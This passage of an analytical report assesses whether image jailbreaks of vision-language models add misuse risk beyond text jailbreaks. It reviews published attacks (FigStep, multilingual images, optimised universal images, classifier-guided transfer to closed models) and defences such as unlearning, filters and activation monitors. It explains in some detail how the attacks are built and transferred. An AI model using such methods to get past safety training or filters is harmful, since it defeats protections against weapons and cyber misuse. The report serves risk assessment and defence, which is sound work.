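The best image attack may also be better than any in these tests, because researchers have spent less time looking for image attacks than for text attacks. FigStep, a simple attack from 2023, beat four newer and more elaborate attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, so testing only the newer ones would have missed the most effective of the five. A comparison of two weak attacks doesn't show which channel would be more effective if researchers put equal effort into both.

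### Images in other languages

An attacker can also combine an image with an unusual language. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, drew harmful requests from a public collection and used machine translation to produce versions in six further languages. They sent each request as text and as a plain image of the same words, with and without one well-known stock jailbreak in text. The table gives the better of the two text conditions and the better of the two image conditions:

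| Model | English: text | English: image | Best language for text | Best language for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 5% | 3% (French) | 32% (Valencian) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21% | 14% | 21% (English) | 29% (Slovenian) |
| Qwen2-VL | 5% | 5% | 14% (Slovenian) | 29% (Slovenian) |

In English, image attacks did slightly better than text attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, text did better on Llama 4 Scout, and the two tied on Qwen2-VL. But when the attacker could choose the language, images did clearly better on all three models.

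Using Slovenian and putting the request in an image seem to reinforce each other. On GPT-4.1 mini, requests typed in Slovenian succeeded 2% of the time and images of English text 5%, but images of Slovenian text succeeded 21% of the time. Developers have probably given their models few examples of refusals in Slovenian, and fewer in images of Slovenian text. An image can therefore make a second weakness more useful to an attacker than it would be in text, and tests in English alone would miss this.

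The text baseline is weak because it uses a widely known jailbreak, the easiest kind for a developer to train against, and this one made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini. Derner and Batistič also note that translation errors could have changed the success rates. The judge model counted any "harmful or inappropriate" answer as a success, so an answer could count without giving dangerous help. Their experiment is good evidence that images weaken refusals in less common languages, but weaker evidence that an attacker with a good text jailbreak would gain much from adding images.

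### The missing count

None of these papers appears to report how many requests succeeded only with an image or audio, which would measure the added risk directly. Hughes and colleagues come closest by reporting correlations between channels and charting how many tries 15 sample requests took in each run.

Every experiment described here had to record which requests succeeded in order to calculate a success rate. Derner and Batistič have published their code and data, so someone could make at least part of this count without running a new experiment.

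A list of the requests would be even more useful than their number. If the ten requests that succeeded only with images on Gemini 1.5 Flash were all for insulting messages, blocking image jailbreaks would prevent little serious harm. If they were for weapons instructions, those ten could matter more than the other 149.

### How far the tests reach serious misuse

The requests vary widely in severity. HarmBench includes a request for instructions on making chlorine gas at home and another for tools that collect email addresses from websites. One of the Appen pairs is a request for a pop singer's home address. A channel could score well on average across such requests without giving much help to someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

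*Beyond Text* deals most directly with weapons. A version of FigStep that splits the harmful words across several images succeeded on up to 89% of the paper's weapons requests to the Llama 4 models, far above the rate for the same requests in plain text. But Llama 4 is an open-weight model, so an attacker doesn't need an image to get past its safeguards. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, image attacks peaked at 17–24% of weapons requests. Neither comparison includes a strong text jailbreak.

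The studies also don't establish that the answers would have worked, because none had specialists check whether the instructions were correct. Hughes and colleagues had people review every apparent success, but counted an answer if it gave any relevant information, even if it was incomplete. Azulay and colleagues required clear and actionable information, a stricter test, but their judges were three language models, two of which were also among the models under attack. Equal success rates would overstate the value of image or audio requests to an attacker if those requests produce less accurate answers than text does, and understate it if they produce more accurate ones.

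The tests also did not cover all the safeguards of a finished product. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker using the same service could. Most of the other tests also reached the models through services for software developers, whose safeguards can differ from those of a consumer chatbot. A developer's filters might stop text and image attacks at different rates, which would change the comparison.

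None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models on which images have the most room to add risk. The closest evidence comes from older models by the same developers. Text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on GPT-5.2. On Claude Haiku 4.5, an image attack led by six points, but better text attacks might have closed that gap. Neither result suggests a large advantage for images, but these older models lacked the safeguards that now protect the most dangerous capabilities.

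## Whether image attacks are cheaper or more universal

Anyone could have made most of the images in those comparisons without a model's weights. The claims that image attacks take less effort and are more universal than text attacks rest mainly on optimised images, which normally can't be made without the weights of some model. If people could easily use such images to get help from the leading closed models, premise 3 of the redundancy argument would fail for anyone who finds text jailbreaks too slow or too difficult.

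### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

To optimise an image, an attacker needs pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, and a measure of how close the model is to giving those answers. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used the standard measure, the negative log-likelihood:

L(image) = − Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(answerₙ | requestₙ, image).

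Here n counts the requests, m counts the models under attack, and pₘ is the probability that model m assigns to the compliant answer when given the request and the image. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the outcome is certain and grows more negative as the outcome becomes less likely. Because of the minus sign, the loss L is large when the models are unlikely to comply and approaches zero as they all become certain to comply.

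The compliant answers don't have to contain any dangerous knowledge. In AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, each answer is "Sure" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins an answer this way tends to complete it.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. A single computation gives the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number would affect the loss. Gradient descent uses the gradient to adjust the numbers repeatedly to reduce the loss, and each round of adjustments is called a gradient step.

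A text-attack algorithm has to replace whole tokens instead. The best-known automated text attack, GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a string of about 20 tokens to add to the end of a request. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 3.2 million ways to change one token in the string. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of which changes would help, so the algorithm tests a selection of them and keeps the best.

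The formula also explains why one image can serve many requests. The same image appears in every term of the sum, so the algorithm favours pixel changes that make the model more likely to comply in general, which lower every term, over changes that help with only one request. The image may then work on requests that weren't used to build it.

Two papers from 2023 started this line of research. Carlini and colleagues, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used optimised images to make early open vision-language models produce toxic text. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could make a model comply with many different harmful prompts. Both teams had white-box access to the models they attacked.

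### Cheap and universal on the attacked models

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves. (Their paper is a later version of *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*) The models differed in their vision encoders, language models and training data, and in whether the language model had received safety training. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful the answers were.

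Optimising each image to jailbreak a single model took fewer than 500 gradient steps, and safety training of the language model made no clear difference to that number. The researchers then optimised single images against groups of eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group after about as many steps as one model had taken, and it also worked on requests that the researchers had not used in the optimisation.

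For someone with the weights, then, both claims are true. An optimised image is quick to make, and it works on many requests.

The images did little or nothing to models outside the attacked group. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model with an attacked model didn't help, and neither did optimising the image for much longer. The researchers then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between models that started out identical and differed in one detail of their training:

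| How the target differed from the attacked model | Rating without the attack | Rating with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the same training data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| An extra first stage that trained only the connector | no clear change | no clear change |

The rating on the attacked model itself was about 87.5%. These percentages are scores for harmful helpfulness, not the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. Transfer improved when the researchers attacked more near-copies of the target. With eight, the ratings came close to the maximum, except for the target with the extra training stage, which still resisted.

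The last row of the table suggests that the connector between the encoder and the language model strongly affects how a model responds to an optimised image. Two models can share an encoder and a starting language model and still respond differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable images despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

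*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* claims notable transfer, which conflicts with the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, but its evidence for transfer is weak. It counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count, and it didn't report how often the target models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of its showcase prompts to the same target model without an image, they got nearly the same harmful answer. The claimed success rate on that model, about 25%, was also close to the rate at which their own models complied without an attack.

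### Why the images fail on other models

One possible explanation is that the algorithm has too many images to choose from. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about 10^104 forms, while a 512 by 512 image can take about 10^1,900,000. The algorithm can therefore easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight models at once, without finding a weakness that other models share. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

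In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found more direct signs of the same problem. They optimised images against the open model LLaVA-v1.5 and then made tiny changes to the model's weights. A change of 0.0002 was enough to make an attack fail, and two separately trained models differ by far more than that.

They also mixed the model's internal response to a successful attack image with its response to an ordinary one. At layer 31, late in the model, the attack still worked when the attack image contributed 60% of the mixture, but at layer 11 it had to contribute more than 90%. The attack apparently depends on details of early processing, which are likely to differ between models. As the optimisation continued, the images relied more on very fine patterns that carry little meaning.

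These explanations suggest a remedy. If an attacker forces the algorithm to find coarser or more meaningful patterns, the image may transfer better.

### What newer attacks achieve on closed models

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this remedy in an attack called UltraBreak. At each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, so that only patterns that survive those changes help the attack. It also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and it accepts outputs close in meaning to the intended answer rather than requiring exact words. The finished image contains shapes that look like letters.

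They built one image against one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, using 50 requests. Each request came with a text prompt that asked for steps and told the model how to begin its answer. On AdvBench, they tested the same kind of prompt with and without the image:

| Open model | Prompt alone | Prompt with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 30% |
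| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 91% | 93% |

Three of these models complied far more often with the image, even though it was built against a different model. So the finding that image attacks transfer little or not at all no longer holds for small open models in general. On LLaVA, however, the text prompt accounted for nearly all of the effect.

Older methods still failed to transfer to other models in the same tests. An attack that optimises an image and a text suffix together succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests to the model it targeted, but on an average of only 5% for the other five models. Those five complied with 6% of requests when there was no attack.

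The leading closed models matter more for added risk, and the three newest attacks got very different results on them:

| Study | Closed model | No attack | With optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Cui and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Cui and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
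| Cui and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | no figure | 1–3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | no figure | 1–5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | no figure | 6–19% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | GPT-5.6 | no figure | 42% |
| *Jailbreak Connectivity* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | no figure | 47% |

UltraBreak helped somewhat on three small or old commercial models but not on the two frontier models. The percentages for the frontier models are all even numbers, which suggests a test of 50 requests. If so, adding the image got one more answer from GPT-5 and five fewer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both differences could easily be due to chance. For the other three models, the researchers had removed the most harmful requests, so those results are weak evidence about serious misuse.

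Cui and colleagues blame the failure on the size of the model they used to build the image. Among open models, images built on a larger model generally transferred better, and larger targets were harder to attack. They expect that a larger source model would let the attack work on larger targets, but they lacked the resources to test this at frontier scale.

FORCE, the attack in Lin and colleagues' paper, makes an image rely less on early layers and fine patterns. They tested 300 requests, 100 from each of three collections, on three closed models, allowing up to 100 images per request. FORCE succeeded in 49 of the 900 attempts, compared with 37 for the ordinary method. They report an average improvement of 70%, but on GPT-5 the number of successes rose from two to six in 300 requests.

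Even those few successes took many tries. In its best result on GPT-5, FORCE got three answers from about 9,700 submissions, or one for every 3,200. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it got one for every 440. Some of these answers might have come from repetition alone, since the closed-model results don't include a comparison with 100 tries of an ordinary picture. The sample answers are also mild. Claude Sonnet 4's recommends licensed pest controllers for poisoning birds, and GPT-5's gives cautious advice on cannabis edibles.

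### The exception: Jailbreak Connectivity

*Jailbreak Connectivity*, from October 2026, reports far better results for the attacker. Its method starts with two images that each jailbreak an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for the same request. Gradually blending one image into the other gives a straight path between them, but some images along it fail. The method bends the path until images all along it work. In one test, 12 of 21 evenly spaced images succeeded on the straight path, and all 21 succeeded on the curved one.

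To attack a closed model, the method then trains two small classifiers on that model's observed behaviour. One predicts whether the model will answer when given a particular image, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. The algorithm uses both predictions to choose a path whose images should also work on the closed model.

On the same requests, the new method succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for the typographic attack FigStep. Some of the requests involve less serious misuse, such as financial advice and political lobbying, but the new method also worked on more dangerous topics. On GPT-5.6, it succeeded on 44% of requests for malicious software and 49% of those about physical harm. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 44% and 39%.

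These rates don't show how much risk the attacks add. The paper tested plain text requests on its open models but not on the closed ones. GPT-5 complied with 24% of Cui and colleagues' requests without any attack, so the closed models' rate of compliance with plain text requests could be substantial. A single AI judge decided what counted as harmful, and nobody checked whether the answers would work.

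The method also requires more than black-box access usually suggests, because an attacker must train the classifiers on the closed model's responses to many jailbreak images. The second classifier needs examples of both successes and failures, so the attacker must already have another jailbreak that works at least some of the time. The method is therefore poorly suited to breaking a model that has resisted all other attacks, and the preparatory attempts could expose the attacker's account to monitoring.

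The attack's success seems to depend heavily on these responses. In tests on two open models, removing the classifier that predicts refusals reduced the success rate from 70% to 39% on InternVL3.5 and from 79% to 56% on Gemma 3. An attacker who couldn't collect responses from a closed model might have a success rate much lower than 42%.

The result on GPT-5.6 doesn't support the claim of universality either, because the method made images for particular requests when attacking closed models. The paper tested its universal image only on open models, where it succeeded on 34 of 40 unseen requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it targeted, and on 22 of 40 to InternVL3.5-8B. Of the three newest attacks, only UltraBreak used one image for many different requests to a frontier closed model, and it made no clear difference there.

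### The dilemma about weights

The loss that an image attack minimizes depends on the model's weights as well as on the pixels. Someone who has the weights can therefore use the same requests, answers and algorithm to adjust the weights instead of an image. The resulting model complies with typed requests, so an attack image gives this person nothing new, even if it takes very little compute to make.

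An attacker without the model's weights has to build the image on another model and hope it transfers. The 500 gradient steps and the success on held-back requests matter to this attacker only if the image also works on the closed model. At the reported speed, UltraBreak's 1,300 steps take about 2.7 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. If renting the chip costs $3 an hour, the image costs about $8, which is spent for nothing if the image doesn't work on GPT-5.

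Optimised images are easy to make and universal mainly for people who don't need them. Attackers also have less need for an image the better it transfers to a closed model, because transfer seems to depend on how similar the open and closed models are. If the best source for an image is an open model almost as large and capable as the closed one, that open model can probably give much of the same help directly.

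However, a small open model might process images much as a large closed one does and still know far less. The small model would then be useless to an attacker as a source of help but valuable for building images to attack the large one.

One person could also make an image and share it with thousands of people who lack model weights or expertise. Only one person would then have to do the work of making it, but the image would still have to transfer to the models the others use. The same person could instead share a text jailbreak or a modified open model, so being easy to share isn't an advantage specific to images.

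### Images that need no weights

Typographic images avoid the dilemma because anyone can write a request in a picture without gradients, special hardware or a copy of the model. Cui and colleagues compared UltraBreak with FigStep, a typographic attack, on five open models that were not used to build the UltraBreak image. FigStep succeeded on 67% of requests on average and UltraBreak on 71%, though FigStep did better on two of the five models.

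FigStep needs a new picture for each request, but this is a very small burden for an attacker because a short program can turn any sentence into an image. The reusable part of FigStep is its template, and a template that works on most requests is as much a universal jailbreak as a single picture that does. An optimised image is more universal only in the sense that the attacker can reuse the same file unchanged.

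But typographic images aren't optimized by gradient descent, so the continuity of pixels gives them no advantage over text. Like most text jailbreaks, they depend on someone thinking of a form of request that refusal training missed. They may still succeed where text fails, but direct comparisons have given mixed results.

Randomly varying the prompt also requires no access to the model's weights, but in Hughes and colleagues' main comparison it worked better on text than on typographic images with the same number of tries. This is evidence against the claim that image attacks are cheaper, at least when an attacker pays for each try.

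### Closed models with open relatives

The dilemma is also weaker if a closed model shares components with an open one. For example, a company could train an open VLM a little further and sell access to the result without publishing its weights. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that an image built on the open original might partly transfer to the company's model, but that further training would weaken the effect. Several public near-copies of the product would help the attacker.

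For misuse, the open original without its safeguards would usually be a good substitute for such a product. But if further training gave the product a dangerous ability that the original lacks, perhaps in biology or computer security, an image attack might unlock it.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing only a vision encoder wasn't enough for image attacks to transfer between models, but they optimised their images through the whole model. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* needed only the encoder, so it might work on a closed model with a public encoder. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose which encoders they use, which makes this attack harder to use against them.

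Some developers of closed models also publish smaller open ones. The title of Google's first paper on its Gemma models describes them as "based on Gemini research and technology", but that doesn't establish that a Gemma and a Gemini model share any components. *Jailbreak Connectivity* attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro with images built on a Qwen model, so its results don't show whether images built on a Gemma model would have worked better.

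Evidence from the Qwen family is ambiguous about whether images transfer better between related models. UltraBreak's image, built on Qwen2-VL, succeeded on 72% of AdvBench requests to the older Qwen-VL-Chat but only 36% to the newer Qwen2.5-VL, not much more than the 30% on the unrelated GLM and Kimi models. Belonging to the same family therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer well. Testing images built on Gemma against Gemini would be more informative. If they transferred, attackers could use a weak open model to attack a much stronger closed one, and the dilemma would no longer protect the closed model.

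### Comparison with universal text jailbreaks

People who argue that image attacks add risk usually assume that text attacks take a lot of work, which is fair for automated text attacks with white-box access. But text attacks may transfer better between models. Schaeffer and colleagues say GCG, an automated text attack, heavily inspired their study of image jailbreaks because Zou and colleagues had reported that GCG suffixes built on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. If that is right, the text attack transferred to closed models in 2023, while the image attack, which takes less work, hardly transferred even to other open models in 2024.

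*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) disputes the text result. Cui and colleagues also describe the transfer of such suffixes as limited, and attribute this to their short length and discrete tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues instead suspect that a short string of tokens transfers better because it leaves less room for solutions that fit only one model.

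Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack directly. They built GCG suffixes on the language model Mistral-7B and images on LLaVA-v1.5, then tried both on 100 requests to each of five open VLMs:

| Target model | GCG text suffixes | FORCE images | Least that images add |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 74% | 69% | 0 points |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 53% | 92% | 39 points |
| Idefics3-8B | 34% | 64% | 30 points |
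| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 13% | 2% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5% | 11% | 6 points |

The last column is the image success rate minus the text success rate, or zero where text did better. Images did better on three models and text on two, so neither channel transfers better in general. How closely the models are related may explain part of the pattern. Text did best on a model built on Mistral, and images did best on InstructBLIP, which uses a version of the Vicuna language model, as LLaVA-v1.5 does. The comparison may also favour images, because they had up to 100 tries per request and the paper doesn't give the number of tries for text.

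If the baseline includes every system an attacker could use, the 39-point difference on InstructBLIP adds no risk, because anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards. Lin and colleagues don't report the same comparison for GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

GCG understates what attackers can do with text. Hand-written jailbreaks don't require access to a model's gradients or weights, and AISI's experts found a universal one for each system they tested. No optimised image has been shown to work as broadly on a closed frontier model.

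An attacker can also improve a text jailbreak after reading a refusal, because a person can understand the text. A person can't interpret the pixels of an optimised image in this way, so without gradients from the closed model, the attacker must guess what to change or collect many responses to train classifiers like those in *Jailbreak Connectivity*.

Text jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find for some models, and FAR.AI's search found no universal one for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Jailbreak Connectivity* reports a 42% success rate for optimised images on GPT-5.6. Together, these results are the best available hint that images might beat ready-made text on a strong model.

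The two results are hard to compare. *Jailbreak Connectivity* made images for particular requests, used a looser standard of success, and averaged over 13 topics, many of them milder than FAR.AI's weapons and cyber domains. An attack with a 42% average would also have missed FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, and many of FAR.AI's failed text attacks may have worked on some requests.

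A fair test would give GPT-5.6 the same weapons and cyber requests as plain text, with the best available text jailbreaks, and with the optimised images. It would also include the cost of every response needed to train the image attack's classifiers. If the images still got more useful answers for less money, they would be cheaper in the sense that matters for premise 3, even if each request needed its own image.

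## Whether image attacks are harder to patch

Image attacks could weaken premise 2 over time if they are harder to patch than text attacks, even if today they take no less effort and are no more universal.

Developers can patch jailbreaks in the model's refusal training, its input filters, its output filters, or the monitoring of accounts. How well a patch designed for text works against image attacks depends on which of these it changes.

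### The gap in refusal training

When Azulay and colleagues sent cipher requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, the model refused 95% of the typed ones but only 46% of those drawn as symbols. A further 37% of the drawn requests failed because the model misunderstood them, compared with under 1% of the typed ones.

The gap can appear even when the image adds nothing to the request. *PolyJailbreak* tested 400 harmful requests on two open models, typed alone and with various pictures:

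| Input | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request alone | 37.0% | 24.3% |
| With a blank white image | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| With an image of the request in writing | 76.5% | 3.5% |
| With a picture on the same topic | 74.5% | 11.8% |
| At least one of eight versions worked | 95.0% | 34.3% |

Adding a blank image made LLaVA much more likely to comply with the same typed prompt. Every kind of image made Llama 3.2 Vision less likely to comply.

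*PolyJailbreak* attributes the difference to how developers added vision. LLaVA's developers retrained the language model to work with images, which may have disturbed what it had learned about refusing. Llama's developers left the language model unchanged and inserted layers that bring in visual information. Without an image, those layers add nothing, so the model handles typed requests exactly as before. But the two models differ in other ways, including their safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

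The paper's internal measurements don't settle the matter either. They give the ratio of the distance between harmful and harmless requests in the model's internal activity to the spread within each group. Near the end of LLaVA's processing, a blank image reduced this ratio from 0.45 to 0.34. For Llama, the ratio fell proportionally more, from 1.88 to 0.93, yet Llama complied less often.

The bottom row of the table comes close to measuring added risk. Having images as well as text raised the share of requests answered by 58 percentage points on LLaVA and 10 on Llama. However, the baseline is a single try of a plain request, while the combined figure includes seven more tries, so a good text jailbreak, or even repeating the plain request, might have produced much of the same gain.

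Whether a harmful request is disguised may matter more than whether it arrives as text or as an image. In Qwen3-VL-32B, Azulay and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. The pattern was strongest for harmful typed requests, weaker for harmful pictures, and weakest when they disguised the request by replacing the harmful item with a harmless one, in either text or pictures. Training a model to refuse disguised text requests might therefore also reduce some of its extra vulnerability to image attacks.

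### How far text-only training carries over

Collecting harmful requests in image form takes a lot of work, so developers would benefit if text-only training were enough. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this on two versions of LLaVA using unlearning, a type of further training meant to remove a behaviour. The training minimises

L = −0.5A + B + C.

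A is the loss on harmful answers, B is the loss on refusals of the same requests, and C measures how far the model's answers to ordinary requests have drifted from the original model's. Because A has a minus sign, minimising L raises A, which makes harmful answers less likely. Lowering B makes refusals more likely, and lowering C preserves the model's normal abilities. The researchers adjusted only the language model and used no images.

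Even so, the success rate of the image attack from *Jailbreak in pieces* fell from 76% to 8% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 55% to 2% on LLaVA-1.6. On a more varied collection of image attacks, the success rate fell from around 40% to under 2% on both models.

Training on images did no better. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on FigStep's typographic images alone, the first attack still succeeded 61% of the time. Fine-tuning on a broad collection of image attacks reduced this to 8%, so the breadth of the examples seems to have mattered more than whether they included images. Text-only training took about two hours on one chip and image training about 14. Both are trivial for a large developer, and collecting the examples takes more work.

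In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered a less encouraging explanation for such results. In common tests of image safety, the typed text often reveals the harm, so a model can refuse without understanding the picture. They checked four collections of image-text pairs with Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's safeguard classifier for images and text. In each collection, nearly every pair it flagged was also harmful on the text alone, with a difference of less than one percentage point.

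They then built 2,241 pairs in which the typed text is harmless. In one, a question about getting fast results with "this equipment" accompanies a picture of drugs and syringes. The table shows how often each model refused or gave a suitable warning:

| Model | No extra safety training | Fine-tuned on text | Fine-tuned on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 9% | 15% | 28% |
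| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14% | 67% | 78% |

Text-only training produced about half as much improvement as image training on the smaller LLaVA model, a third as much on the larger one, and more than four-fifths as much on Qwen2-VL. How much carries over from text therefore varies greatly between models, and image examples helped in every case. Many of the pairs concern sexual content, hate or self-harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about weapons and cyberattacks.

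Leaked text doesn't explain all the carry-over. In one sample exchange published by Chakraborty and colleagues, the typed prompt asks only how to make the objects in a picture. The retrained model begins to describe them as drug equipment, then declines. The training also worked on images, perhaps because it targeted harmful answers, which the model writes in text whatever form the request takes.

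In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a different defence, circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal activity associated with harmful answers. They trained the defence only on text and then built new attacks against the protected model, Chameleon-7B. Optimised images succeeded on 70–71% of requests without the defence and 0–4% with it. The success rate of GCG, a text attack, fell from 64% to 10%. The best single image built to work on many requests still succeeded 10% of the time.

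These defences can seriously damage the model. Circuit breakers often made Chameleon produce gibberish, and the researchers did not count answers with more than 15 special characters as successful attacks. When Hu and colleagues applied text-only unlearning to LLaVA-1.5, the model repeated itself and scored zero on two tests of general ability. Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on questions about pictures, so the damage may depend on the settings or the test. Ordinary fine-tuning on text did much less harm.

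### A later test with more varied images

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated text-only unlearning on three open models that connect images to the language model in different ways. Afterward, standard FigStep images succeeded less than 5% of the time on all three. They then wrote harmful requests into images in 11 styles, including role play, obfuscated writing and other languages. The models did not refuse 58–69% of these requests, and Llama Guard 4, a successor to the classifier that Hu and colleagues used, classified 16–39% of the answers as unsafe.

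The true success rate is probably between the two sets of figures. The higher figures count every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense. The lower ones depend on a classifier that missed 49% of the answers that human reviewers considered unsafe.

Balaji and colleagues conclude that text-only unlearning is shallow and that typographic images can recover the forbidden behaviour. The second conclusion is less well supported than the first because the researchers didn't type requests in the same 11 styles to the text-trained models. Role play or a foreign language can weaken refusals in text too, so the images may have contributed only part of the effect.

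Their other results suggest that it makes sense to start with text. Changing only the vision encoder or the connector had no effect on responses to typed requests, whereas changing the language model affected responses to both typed and image requests. Training on images also carried over to text less well than training on text carried over to images. Llama Guard 4 classified 3–14% of answers to typed requests as unsafe after image-only unlearning, depending on the model, but less than 0.5% of answers to FigStep images after text-only unlearning.

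Balaji and colleagues also propose limiting unlearning to the parts of the model that most influence the other channel. They use a small set of examples from that channel to find those parts, but don't train on the examples. With this method, Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the answers to the varied images. That is weak evidence that the method closed the gap, because LLaVA still failed to refuse 47% of those images, and Llama Guard 4 missed 74% of unsafe answers from models that had undergone unlearning.

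### Known image attacks that still work

The history of FigStep suggests that some image attacks survive because developers haven't fixed them, even though they could. Anyone who looks at a FigStep image can see the attack, yet it was the best image attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the tests by Azulay and colleagues, and it succeeded on 49% of requests to Qwen3-VL-235B. It rarely worked on GPT-5.2.

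OpenAI's early work on image refusals may explain the low rate on GPT-5.2, but the rate would also be low if the model refused more requests of every kind.

Fixing one image attack may leave others open. Gemini 3 Flash answered only 10% of the FigStep requests but nearly all of the visual cipher requests. The textual cipher worked almost as well, so the model's main weakness appears to be ciphers rather than images. A fix that covered only images would leave most of that weakness in place.

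Old text attacks can also keep working on new releases, as one did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attack's persistence is therefore poor evidence that its channel is harder to patch, unless the developer has seriously tried to patch it.

### Filters on the input

A filter that handles only text can't detect a request written in an image, because it receives only the harmless prompt typed alongside the image. Improving the filter's understanding of text won't help. The developer has to convert the image to text first or use a filter that accepts images.

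Character recognition is an easy fix for ordinary typographic attacks. It may also help against the visual cipher of Azulay and colleagues, because the key has to spell out the words of the request, though out of order and among decoys. It can't recover a harmful word that the attacker has removed from a book cover and left for the model to infer.

Captioning the whole image has a similar limit. If a banana replaces a bomb in a photograph, an accurate caption may mention only the banana. Hu and colleagues gave models captions in place of the images in 200 of their pairs. The share of safe responses rose from 16% to 22.5% on Qwen2-VL but fell from 17% to 11.5% on InternVL2.5. They tested the models' own responses rather than a separate filter, but the result suggests that captions can lose the information that reveals the harm.

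Screening the picture alone doesn't solve the problem either. Two widely used explicit-image detectors flagged none of the pictures in Hu and colleagues' collection. Many of those pictures are acceptable on their own and become harmful only when combined with the question.

A classifier that considers text and images together can in principle recognise the combination, but early ones were unreliable. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 91% of the pairs in one of the four older collections but only 31% in another, even though the typed text often stated the harm. Hu and colleagues used the much larger GPT-4o to judge their own collection because it handled such combinations better. Checking every request with a large model would be expensive, but a developer could send it only suspicious requests, as Anthropic does with text.

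Developers could also monitor the model's internal activity. Azulay and colleagues estimated which words Qwen3-VL-8B favoured at each stage of processing. After they replaced a dangerous object with a harmless one, words for the dangerous object remained prominent in the later stages. This makes sense, because the model can't answer a hidden request without interpreting it. A monitor could look for the hidden meaning without having to recognise every disguise.

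Anthropic's newest classifiers already use the model's internal activity for their first check. A monitor of this kind trained only on typed requests might miss harmful images, since the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B was weaker for harmful images than for harmful text. Developers would have to test it on both text and images.

### Why small pixel changes are hard to stop

Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image's pixels can make an image classifier misidentify it. Nobody has found a complete defence. A simple model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the n numbers that make up an image, and an attacker may change each number by at most ε. By raising the numbers with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the attacker changes the score by

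ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. Suppose these numbers run from 0 to 1 and every weight has a size of 0.001. If the attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score moves by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.003, so the deliberate change has nearly 900 times the effect. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can accumulate in much the same way.

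This is why a model can withstand ordinary noise and still fail against an optimised image. Developers can train it on attacked images, which helps against similar attacks but takes computing power and often reduces accuracy. They can also blur, compress or resize incoming images to destroy fine patterns. An attacker who expects this can look for patterns that survive, as Cui and colleagues did with UltraBreak.

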